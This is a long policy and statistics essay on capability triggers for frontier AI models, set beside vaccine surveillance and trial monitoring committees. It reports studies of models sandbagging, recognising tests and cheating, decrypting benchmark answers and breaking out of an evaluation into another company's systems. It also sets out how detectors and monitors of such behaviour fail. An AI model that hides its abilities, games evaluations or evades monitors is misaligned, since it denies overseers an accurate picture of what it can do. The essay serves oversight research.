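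Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's own figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, especially reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to complete long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. It would also be easy to game because a developer near the limit could, for example, adjust a model's stated probabilities so that it predicts the test text less well but remains just as useful.

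The acceleration of 2024 supports Kaplan's main objection. If reinforcement learning caused much of it, a perplexity trend might have shown little change while the capability index rose almost twice as fast as before. A sudden fall in perplexity could still signal that progress in initial training had sped up. But little change in the trend should not be enough to rule out faster progress at a developer, at least without separate figures for how much reinforcement learning the developer does and what its finished models can do.

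## Allowing for models that hide their abilities

A developer could game a limit on perplexity by making its model look weaker than it is. The model might do the same on any test, if it recognises the test and has some reason to score badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on an evaluation sandbagging. The error rates given so far assume that a model fails a trial only through lack of ability or bad luck, and sandbagging breaks that assumption. Running more trials averages out bad luck but may do nothing about sandbagging, because sandbagging lowers the success rate the trials measure.

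### What withheld successes do to a test

In Wald's test of 5% against 15%, the evidence drifts towards firing the trigger if the model succeeds more than 9.2% of the time, and towards clearing it otherwise. If a model with a true rate of 15% deliberately fails more than about 39% of its trials, its observed rate falls below 9.2%. The table uses Wald's approximation and compares the original test with a much longer one with error rates of 0.1%.

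| Trials failed on purpose | Success rate the evaluator sees | Chance the trigger fires (5% error rates) | Chance the trigger fires (0.1% error rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 12% | 82% | 97% |
| 39% | 9.2% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 26% | 8% |
| 67% | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |

The longer test helps against a model that deliberately fails a fifth of its trials, but it makes the wrong answer more likely if the model deliberately fails half. In the second case, the likelihood ratio after 500 trials would typically be about 1/28,000, which would look like overwhelming evidence of safety. A model that deliberately fails two-thirds of its trials succeeds exactly as often as an acceptable one, so counting successes can't distinguish them.

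If a model may be hiding its abilities, success on a test still shows that it has the ability, but failure shows that it lacks the ability only if we assume it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) gives the example of a system with "very high risk" hacking abilities that evaluators wrongly classify as "medium risk" because it underperformed.

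Successes need checking too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, asked to find obscure information on the web, recognised the test and decrypted the answers. This demonstrated an ability, though not the one the test was designed to measure. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, estimated how many cases the monitor missed, and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds.

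### Including sandbagging in the likelihood ratio

An evaluator can include this doubt in the calculation. Let s be the probability that a model over the threshold would sandbag on the test. L is the ordinary likelihood ratio, and M is the ratio for a model that sandbags. Then

combined ratio = (1 − s) × L + s × M

If sandbagging makes a dangerous model look exactly like an acceptable one, M is 1 and the combined ratio can't fall below s. With s at 10%, the odds of danger can fall at most tenfold, as with a proxy task that might miss the danger. The test then can't clear any model, because the combined ratio can't reach Wald's lower boundary of 1/19. The trigger becomes only slightly harder to fire, because the ordinary ratio has to reach 21 instead of 19.

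The cap matters most when a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is 100 times as bad, and 10% of models like this one are over the threshold. To justify leaving the safeguards off, the developer needs test results that cut the odds that the model is over the threshold from 1:9 to 1:100. If s is above 9%, no results on this test can do that.

More evaluations do not necessarily help either. If sandbagging on one test were unrelated to sandbagging on another, two clean results with s at 10% could cut the odds up to a hundredfold. But a model may follow a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. Kaur points out that this strategy then shapes everything the evaluators see, which limits what all the results together can show. In the example, twenty clean evaluations might still cut the odds only tenfold.

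Nobody has a good estimate of s. Balesni and colleagues break a related risk into the probabilities that a system can scheme (covertly pursue goals its developers didn't intend), that it will if it can, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. They find this useful for organising the argument, but warn that current methods would very likely give miscalibrated numbers. A developer could instead publish the largest s at which its decision would still hold. Outsiders could then dispute a specific claim, such as "We can leave the safeguards off if the chance of sandbagging is below 9%".

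### Do models sandbag?

Van der Weij and colleagues first formally defined sandbagging for AI evaluations in 2024. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Van der Weij's team showed that prompts or fine-tuning could make language models underperform on chosen tests while keeping their general performance. In the prompting experiments, the team told the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. These experiments showed that models could follow such an instruction, but not that they would underperform without one.

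Meinke and colleagues came closer to that. They gave a model a goal involving mathematical research and information that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts that the model did worse than without this information, and that it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that did so, also underperformed when the researchers gave it no goal, apparently because its training to be helpful gave it a reason to seek deployment.

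More capable models may be better at sandbagging on request. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models took a general-knowledge test normally and were then prompted to hit lower target scores. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more susceptible to these prompts. This is partly expected, since hitting a target score requires following an instruction, so it is weak evidence of what models do unprompted.

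According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 trends report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously. This is some reason to think s was low a year ago, though how strong a reason depends on whether testers would have noticed spontaneous sandbagging.

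Anthropic now considers a model's ability to act covertly when it assesses risk. In its April 2026 risk update, the company listed keeping secrets and reasoning in ways observers can't read among the relevant capabilities, and judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low". Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Incidents can reveal problems that tests have missed, but only after the fact.

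### Can testers tell?

In the most demanding study so far, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at AISI prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing below their real ability on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers verify what these models could do. The other three did not sandbag, although some had harmless odd habits. A blue team, which knew none of this, had to identify the sandbaggers. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew to be honest.

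In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it could also train the models.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

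Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. After the first phase, the blue team was confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. The team had flagged every honest model but only half of the sandbaggers, so a flag in that phase was, taken literally, evidence of honesty. But five models are far too few to estimate detection rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. They also suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence, because winning required at least 90% confidence in every sandbagger.

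The team also wrongly flagged honest models. One was in effect a copy of the trusted comparison model, yet the team ended up 95% confident that it was sandbagging, because they had expected it to be more capable and read its ordinary mistakes as suspicious. Prompting also misled the team, because some honest models improved more with new prompts than one of the sandbaggers did. In an easier trial game, whose honest models had no odd habits, the team caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no honest models.

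Probes did somewhat better. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, in this case for signs of deception. The probes gave clearly higher scores to the sandbagger that the team missed in the first phase, but the team didn't trust those scores enough to change its verdict. The honest models' odd habits also set off some probes. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary between models and struggle to generalise across types of deception, so a developer can't simply validate one on an old model and rely on it for the next.

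Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise should make a model worse if it is not sandbagging, but it may disrupt sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. They tested each model at about 100 noise levels with five random seeds, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models that were not sandbagging, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that were. A classifier using only the ratio was 96.2% accurate on models left out of its training.

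In one test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform but read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It scored 67% on 30 arithmetic problems, while two of the noisy versions scored 100%. A model that still had a 67% chance on each problem would get all 30 right about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation, even when choosing the best of about 500 versions.

The method did much worse on the auditing-game models. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not, compared with about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. Noise often raised the auditing-game models' scores on both kinds of task. The 96.2% accuracy for one way of producing sandbagging therefore can't be assumed to hold for others, including the kind that matters most, which, if it exists, would arise unintentionally in training.

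### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Fine-tuning worked better than any of these methods. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question. For the sandbagger the team had missed, this restored full performance on every test they tried, and their confidence that the model was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on the only test where the other sandbagger underperformed. When the researchers tried fine-tuning on that test after the game, the model's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

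Fine-tuning still gives false positives when used to detect hidden abilities. It raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions and the trusted model's score on a reasoning test by ten points each. It also overstated how much the second sandbagger had been hiding, which was only 13 points when measured using the password.

If a model crosses a capability threshold after light fine-tuning, the developer can act on that score without proving that the model sandbagged. Fine-tuning can also improve a model that wasn't sandbagging, and whether that counts as a false alarm depends on the commitment. For a commitment about weight security, the higher score is the relevant one, because someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model. For a commitment about users who can only send the model messages, the higher score may overstate what they can get it to do.

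In the likelihood ratio, s now becomes the probability that a dangerous model sandbags and still does so after fine-tuning. If s was 10% and fine-tuning works on nine sandbaggers in ten, s falls to 1%, and clean results can cut the odds up to a hundredfold. The evidence for such a high success rate is thin. Fine-tuning worked on both sandbaggers in the main game, but a sample of two gives a 95% lower bound of only 22% on the success rate. Both models also came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag without being trained to.

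Whether training recovers a hidden ability can depend on the type of training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to withhold abilities. Reinforcement learning sometimes failed to recover the ability, because there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Fine-tuning on correct examples recovered it quickly, raising accuracy on one set of biology questions from 80% to 98% in ten training steps. A flat score after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it may appear.

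Correct examples aren't always available. There may be nobody who can write a correct solution to an open-ended research project, and training on another model's solution may disrupt how a reasoning model works. Training on a different task is a poor substitute, because it had almost no effect on the auditing-game model that sandbagged on only one kind of test. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker trusted models or easier tasks. On a coding benchmark, filtered solutions from a smaller model were enough.

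### Awareness of being tested

A model that sandbags only on tests has to recognise them, and newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits flagged 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts for evaluation awareness, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A judge model flagged a transcript if it concluded, from an analysis of the audited model's internal activity, that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

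These percentages are not estimates of s, because a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way throughout. As cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

Experiments that change what a model is told are more useful. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, which it calls very tentative, that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who used only the version with this line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

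*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one would expect models trying to look safe to do better there. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

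Neither study measured whether models hide dangerous abilities, but they suggest that evaluators should worry less about whether a model knows it is being tested and more about whether it can guess what the test measures. Some test questions make this obvious, such as a request for a pathogen protocol.

Reading a model's written reasoning is still one of the better ways to notice deliberate underperformance, but it is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. If models solve more problems without visible reasoning, a transcript with no sign of sandbagging lowers s less.

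### Alarms for inconsistent results

A developer can look for differences in a model's performance that honest effort would not produce. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses a paired design, in which a model answers harmless questions and then repeats the ones it got right, this time with a note presenting them as a dangerous-capability evaluation.

A developer that borrows this design should also repeat the unlabelled version. If a model gets each question right 80% of the time, it will get only about 80% of the selected questions right on a second attempt, even if it tries just as hard. Without the repeat, this drop would look like sandbagging.

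Testing every question both with and without the label avoids the problem. Suppose a model answers 25 questions correctly only without the label and five correctly only with it. If the label has no effect, each of these 30 questions is equally likely to be in either group, and the chance that 25 or more would be answered correctly only without the label is about one in 6,000. Such an alarm shows that the label changed the score. To find out whether the mention of danger caused the change, the evaluator needs a third version with a harmless note of similar length.

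Scores can also be suspiciously low. An acceptable model that should succeed 5% of the time has only a 4.6% chance of failing 60 trials in a row, whereas a model that fails on purpose every time is certain to do so. M is then about 22 instead of 1. With s at 10%, the combined ratio is about 2.2, so failing every trial raises the probability that the model is dangerous. This works only if the evaluator has good reason to expect 5%, for example from similar models, because a model that can't do the task will also fail all 60 trials.

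Other checks are weaker. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions can expose some unnatural answer patterns, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns against relying on this alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) suggests using several auditors at once or hiding the auditor's identity, which makes it harder for a model to judge how far to underperform.

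Because the auditing games produced false positives, all of these should raise alerts rather than trigger expensive action. The alert threshold should exceed the gaps that trusted models show under the same treatment, which reached ten points in those games.

### Lower alert levels and outside evidence

Lowering the alert level allows for some sandbagging without having to detect it. To catch a model that has a true success rate of 15% but deliberately fails half its trials, the upper rate in Wald's test has to be 7.5%. Telling 7.5% from 5% takes about 460 trials on average when the model is dangerous and 520 when it is acceptable, compared with 38 and 52 in the original test. Even with the extra trials, the test can't catch a model that deliberately fails two-thirds of them, because its observed success rate would be 5%, the same as an acceptable model's.

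For most developers, fine-tuning will be cheaper. If fine-tuning has raised the scores of earlier models by up to six points, the developer could lower the alert level by six points for any new version it hasn't fine-tuned. This margin also covers ordinary weak elicitation, which is probably still a more common reason for a low score than a model hiding its abilities.

The developer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on how hard the model tries in a test. The developer can predict a model's score from the amount of computing used in training and the scores of earlier models, and a result far below the prediction deserves investigation. Records of what users accomplish with the model can also reveal abilities it hid in tests, but they are available only after release and include few attempts at the most dangerous tasks.

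### When some sources are corrupted

Change-detection theory includes a worst-case analysis of unreliable sources, in which a source is called Byzantine if it may report anything. The analysis assumes a limit on how many sources are Byzantine, without assuming which ones are.

Ordinary pooling, which adds up the evidence from every area, can miss a change that most areas show. Suppose the true incident rate rises from 5% to 15% in all five product areas, but two areas report only clean cases. With one case per area, the three areas that report accurately add 0.070 each to the total log-likelihood ratio on average, and the other two subtract 0.111 each. The total falls by about 0.012, moving away from the alarm threshold. Mei's method avoids this by summing a separate CUSUM for each area. The CUSUMs for the two areas with only clean reports stay at zero, so they can't cancel the others, and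 the total rises by 0.21.

Corrupted sources may also fake a change. If up to M of the K sources are corrupted, the developer can require alarms from at least M + 1 sources before acting. The corrupted sources then can't trigger the action by themselves. They also can't block it permanently, as long as K is at least 2M + 1 and the change affects every honest source. If K equals 2M, no method can guarantee both, because the data are the same whether half the sources are hiding a real change or the other half are faking one.

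The developer can also add up the CUSUM values after discarding the M highest, so that faked values can't push the total above what the honest sources alone would give. In the worst case, only K − 2M honest sources then contribute after a change. With ten sources and up to two corrupted, six contribute, and the delay is about ten-sixths of what it would be if all ten were trustworthy, when false alarms are rare. If corrupted sources can hide a change but not fake one, the developer doesn't have to discard any values, so eight sources contribute and the delay is ten-eighths as long.

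Sandbagging is closer to this easier case, because a model can fail on purpose but usually can't fake a success on a well-guarded test. A single honest source can then be enough to raise the alarm, provided the developer corrects for the number of sources it watches.

The guarantees depend on counting sources correctly. A developer with twenty benchmarks and a stream of incident reports should count two sources, because benchmarks run on the same model may all be corrupted together. If either source could overstate or understate the model's ability, no rule can guarantee a correct decision. If the benchmarks can only understate it, the incident reports can still trigger an alarm, but only after people have begun to use the model.

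## Responding to an alarm and auditing the trigger

In August 2026, OpenAI had to act on an unconfirmed alarm. Based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests on its Astra model, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

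Before the classification, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had also paused some training for two weeks, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes that pause to an earlier incident that did not involve Astra. In that incident, agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

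OpenAI confirmed the alarm on 1 September, 25 days after announcing it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

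OpenAI was right to begin precautions at the alert, because a slow confirmation then delayed its research more than its safeguards. But in its August announcement, it gave no deadline for a decision and specified no result that would settle it. The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the published examples come from browsers and an operating system. Counting these as "many" was the cautious choice, though another company could have cited the same word as a reason to keep testing. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. In that later announcement, it also judged the new safeguards good enough for release. These judgements may well have been right, but without a plan published beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the standard it would have chosen in July.

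The two episodes also changed OpenAI's rules. Its 2025 framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. A company that rewrites its rules while an alarm is open could easily weaken the rule that applies, but the September decision used the same definition of Critical as the August alert.

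### From a vaccine alarm to changed advice

Vaccine researchers have run triggers like this for two decades, with more of the details fixed beforehand. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects weekly records from health-care organisations that cover about nine million people. Researchers at the CDC first tried Wald's test, which depends on a good guess at the increased risk. *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) explains that Martin Kulldorff and others therefore developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. This test compares "no added risk" with whichever higher risk best fits the data so far.

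Suppose that, at the normal rate, analysts would expect μ cases of an illness among the people vaccinated so far, and c cases have occurred. If c is greater than μ, the best-fitting risk is c/μ times the normal one, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

LLR = μ − c + c ln(c/μ)

If c is μ or less, the LLR is zero. With 10 cases expected, 19 actual cases give an LLR of 3.20 and 20 cases give 3.86.

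Like any generalised likelihood ratio, this one needs a threshold above 20 to keep false alarms within 5%. The threshold depends on how long surveillance will last, and Kulldorff and Silva (2015) give exact values in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. If surveillance is planned to end when the expected number of cases reaches 20, the LLR must reach 3.63, a likelihood ratio of about 38. In the example, it would take 20 cases to raise the alarm. If surveillance is planned to continue until the expected number reaches 1,000, the required ratio is about 76.

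They also found that it helps to require a minimum number of cases before raising the alarm, because otherwise a single early case can trigger it. Requiring at least three cases lowers the alarm level to 3.29 for the same 5% limit. If the vaccine doubles the risk, the chance of detecting this rises from 92.1% to 93.6%, and the alarm comes slightly sooner on average. A developer could use the same rule for ordinary incidents, but it would be a bad rule for an ability so dangerous that one reproduced success is enough to justify an alarm.

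MaxSPRT requires an analysis plan fixed in advance. This is mostly an advantage for a commitment that other people have to trust, although a presentation published by OHDSI (2024), a network of health-data researchers, describes it as "very inconvenient".

One alarm from this system changed national policy. In 2005, US regulators licensed MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox). The next year ACIP, the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, said it preferred MMRV to separate injections. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* describes the monitoring that began in 2007. The researchers used a fixed set of diagnosis codes to count seizures among children aged 12 to 23 months in the 42 days after vaccination. Their baseline was the seizure rate after the older vaccines between 2000 and 2006. They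 set the alarm level to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over several years of weekly analyses.

The alarm came after about 43,000 doses. Investigators found that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination, when the risk was about twice as high as after separate injections. ACIP heard this evidence on 27 February 2008 and dropped its preference for MMRV, according to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP)*. This provisional step had little downside, because separate injections protected children equally well.

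A firm recommendation took another 16 months. Analysts who did not know which vaccine a child had received checked 451 medical charts and confirmed 87% of the cases as febrile seizures (seizures with a fever). Once the data covered about twice as many doses, the estimated risk 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high as after separate injections (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one extra seizure for every 2,300 children. *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine*, by Marin, Broder and colleagues, reports that a study by the manufacturer, Merck, found one for every 2,600. In June 2009 ACIP recommended separate injections for a young child's first dose unless the parents preferred MMRV. The slow confirmation did less harm than it might have because a manufacturing problem had interrupted MMRV supplies since July 2007.

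*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten alarms in three years, nine of them false. The system monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. With the probability of a false alarm limited to 5% for each combination, chance should have produced fewer than two on average. Other causes included inaccurate background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses and unsuitable comparison groups. An alarm level limits only the false alarms that come from chance. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) therefore combines maxSPRT with empirical calibration, which estimates the remaining bias from outcomes that the vaccine is known not to cause. A developer could similarly run its incident detector on a product whose model and users have not changed, where an alarm would point to a fault in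 the measurement.

### Committees that can overrule a boundary

In a clinical trial, a group of experts called a data monitoring committee reviews the results as they accumulate, including any that cross a statistical stopping boundary, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company running the trial appoints the committee's members, but they should be independent of it, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator. They are often the only people who can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative's *Data Monitoring Committees* recommends that the company and the committee agree on a charter before the first patient enrols.

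Janet Wittes, a statistician who has served on such committees, says in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (2022) that committees use the group-sequential limits, or "boundaries", as guidelines. Her example is CURE, a trial that added the drug clopidogrel to aspirin for heart patients. Two-thirds of the way through, the benefit was 3.3 standard errors from zero, past the boundary of 3. But the committee had also seen seven cases of bleeding in the brain in one group and one in the other, and the trial had only three months left. It recommended continuing. The protocol supported this decision, because it required two crossings at least three months apart before the committee would consider stopping early. By the end, the benefit had grown to about 4 standard errors and the bleeding cases stood at seven to five. The extra months settled a doubt about safety that the boundary could not address,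 since it concerned only the benefit.

Biogen planned to stop its two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab if each had less than a 20% chance of eventually succeeding, calculated from the two trials' pooled data. The figures were 0% and 12%, and the committee followed the rule. But the data suggested harm in one trial and benefit in the other. Calculated from its own data alone, the second trial had a 59% chance of success. The FDA later wrote that it would have been more appropriate not to declare the trials futile. Whether the drug works remained in dispute, so the rule may not have given the wrong answer. Its weakness was that it assumed both trials were measuring the same effect, which the data already contradicted. Wittes recommends that rules for stopping a futile trial never be binding.

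AI developers have copied only part of this arrangement. At OpenAI, the group that recommends safeguards consists of the company's own leaders, and senior management can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. This structure does not keep interim results from people whose product depends on them. Secrecy matters in trials because it reduces the chance that people will prejudge the outcome, according to a University of Washington course on monitoring committees.

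### Fixing the procedure in advance

Before collecting any results, a developer should give an outside party a dated plan that specifies the hypothesis, the data that count, the detector, the alarm level and the action. Lieu and colleagues chose outcomes that were clearly defined, serious, plausible and already reported elsewhere, because vaguely defined outcomes had caused false alarms in pilot studies. If publishing the plan would reveal test questions, the developer can instead publish a hash, a short code calculated from the plan's text that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

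Next, the developer should simulate the trigger. With ten thousand simulated histories in which nothing changes, the developer can estimate a 5% false-alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The developer should also replay the trigger on real data. Lieu and colleagues did this for a rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999 because of a rare bowel obstruction. Their method would have raised the alarm in week 16, around the time more doctors' reports were coming to light. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since the researchers already knew which vaccine and illness to look at.

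In a harder test, someone outside the evaluation team plants a change by splicing in results from a model known to have the ability, on a date the team doesn't know. If the team catches 59 out of 59 such changes, the developer can be 95% confident that the team would catch at least 95% of similar ones. *Implementing near real-time vaccine safety surveillance using the Clinical Practice Research Datalink* likewise used a known effect, the link between the measles vaccine and febrile seizures, to test a British system. Planted changes also test the people involved, for example whether anyone reads an alert that arrives on a Friday evening.

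Once the trigger is running, the developer should look at the data often if the method allows for repeated looks. Silva and Kulldorff, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*, conclude that safety monitors should get data as often as possible and test whenever new data arrive. The developer should log every look, including those that lead to no action, and record the version of the data, the value of the statistic and who saw it. Even an e-process loses its guarantee if someone leaves out a batch of results without saying so.

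The plan also needs a deadline for confirming an alert, and a default action if the deadline passes. One of OpenAI's new rules is a good model. If its monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the teams on call have 30 minutes to establish that the flag is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Without a default, a team's failure to agree is in effect a decision to do nothing. Wittes observes that ambiguous cases take longer to resolve, so the alarms that overrun a deadline will often be ones nobody can safely dismiss.

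How the detector restarts depends on how the alarm was resolved. If the developer dismisses the alarm after further tests, it resets the sum to zero and keeps the same baseline. Resetting the sum discards some evidence, so the developer should count dismissals and ask for an outside review if they come too close together. If a faulty measurement caused the alarm, the developer should correct the affected results and recalculate the sum from the last unaffected result. After a confirmed alarm, the developer keeps the safeguards in place and starts a new detector for the next threshold.

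### A completed specification

The specification below is for an invented company and an invented commitment about cyberattacks. It uses the CUSUM for a rise from 5% to 15% and the fixed-size test for the same two rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | If a model can exploit flaws in hardened software in at least 30% of attempts without human help, only vetted security professionals may use it for cyber work, and its weights move to the most secure servers. |
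| Hypotheses | Null: the newest version in training succeeds in at most 5% of attempts. Alternative: at least 15%. |
| Data | 25 attempts a week, each on a different program with a newly planted flaw and $500 of computing. A success is an exploit that runs on the target. Staff first fine-tune a copy on correct solutions, as they did when measuring the 5% baseline. |
| Detector | CUSUM: a success adds 1.10, a failure subtracts 0.11, and the sum never falls below zero. |
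| Alert level | 3.68. This gives one false alert per 1,000 attempts (40 weeks) on average, and a worst-case average delay of 44 attempts (just under two weeks). |
| Confirmation | A second team runs 93 attempts on new tasks. Nine or more successes confirm the alarm, and eight or fewer dismiss it. Each kind of error has about a 5% chance. |
| Deadline and default | 14 days. If the test is unfinished, the alarm counts as confirmed. Nobody new gets access in the meantime. |
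| Action | All safeguards in place within eight weeks of confirmation. |
| Safety buffer | Earlier models took at least 13 weeks to go from 15% to 30%. Detection, confirmation and installation take about 12. |
| Access to results | The evaluation team and a committee of two employees and three outsiders. Product managers learn only of alerts and decisions. |
| Override | Any two committee members can start the action early. Setting aside a confirmed alarm takes four votes and a published reason, and lapses after 30 days. |
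| Missing data | Two consecutive weeks with fewer than 25 valid attempts count as an alert. |
| Log | Every attempt, look and change of software goes to an outside auditor the same day. |
| Restart | After a dismissal, the sum returns to zero. Three dismissals in 26 weeks lead to an outside review. After a confirmation, a new detector starts for the next threshold. |
| Trial run | 10,000 simulated histories, a replay on the last two models and 20 planted rises to 15%. |

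If the two tests' errors are independent, a model that stays at 5% will cause a false confirmed alarm about once in 15 years. If nothing had changed, three dismissals within 26 weeks would happen only about 3% of the time, so a run of dismissals deserves attention even though each one looked harmless.

The safety buffer is the weakest entry because it leaves one week to spare and assumes that future models will improve no faster than earlier ones. The confirmation test has about a 5% chance of dismissing a real alarm. If it does, the detector will need roughly another four weeks to raise and confirm a second one, and the safeguards will be late. The company could fix this by preparing some of the safeguards in advance. Success on planted flaws is also only a proxy for success against real targets, and the table does not show how good a proxy it is.

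### Rules against judgement

Critics of fixed rules would object that "nine successes out of 93" depends on someone's judgement that planted flaws resemble real ones, and that the precision of the count can hide how uncertain that judgement is. A company could also game a published cutoff by training its model to do badly on this kind of task, or by scheduling the confirmation test for a version that it expects to score eight. Circumstances may change in ways that the rule's writers didn't anticipate, as they did for the aducanumab trials. Anthropic gave similar reasons for abandoning tests chosen in advance.

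Judgement has more often led to delay. Anthropic's stricter reading of CB-2, its speed-up estimates of just under two before the November determination, and Google's movable alert thresholds all had reasonable explanations, which makes motivated delay hard to detect. If the people who wrote the threshold can reinterpret it after seeing the result, almost no outcome will show that they broke their promise.

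A committee with the power to dismiss alarms can do more harm than good even if its judgement is usually right. Suppose ten out of 100 models are over the threshold, and the trigger misses 5% of those and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. It will raise about 9.5 real alarms and 4.5 false ones. Suppose the committee then correctly dismisses 80% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. It prevents 3.6 false alarms and adds 0.95 missed crossings. This helps only if a missed crossing is less than 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, the committee can wrongly dismiss no more than about 4% of real alarms for its dismissals to help. A committee under commercial pressure could easily dismiss more than that.

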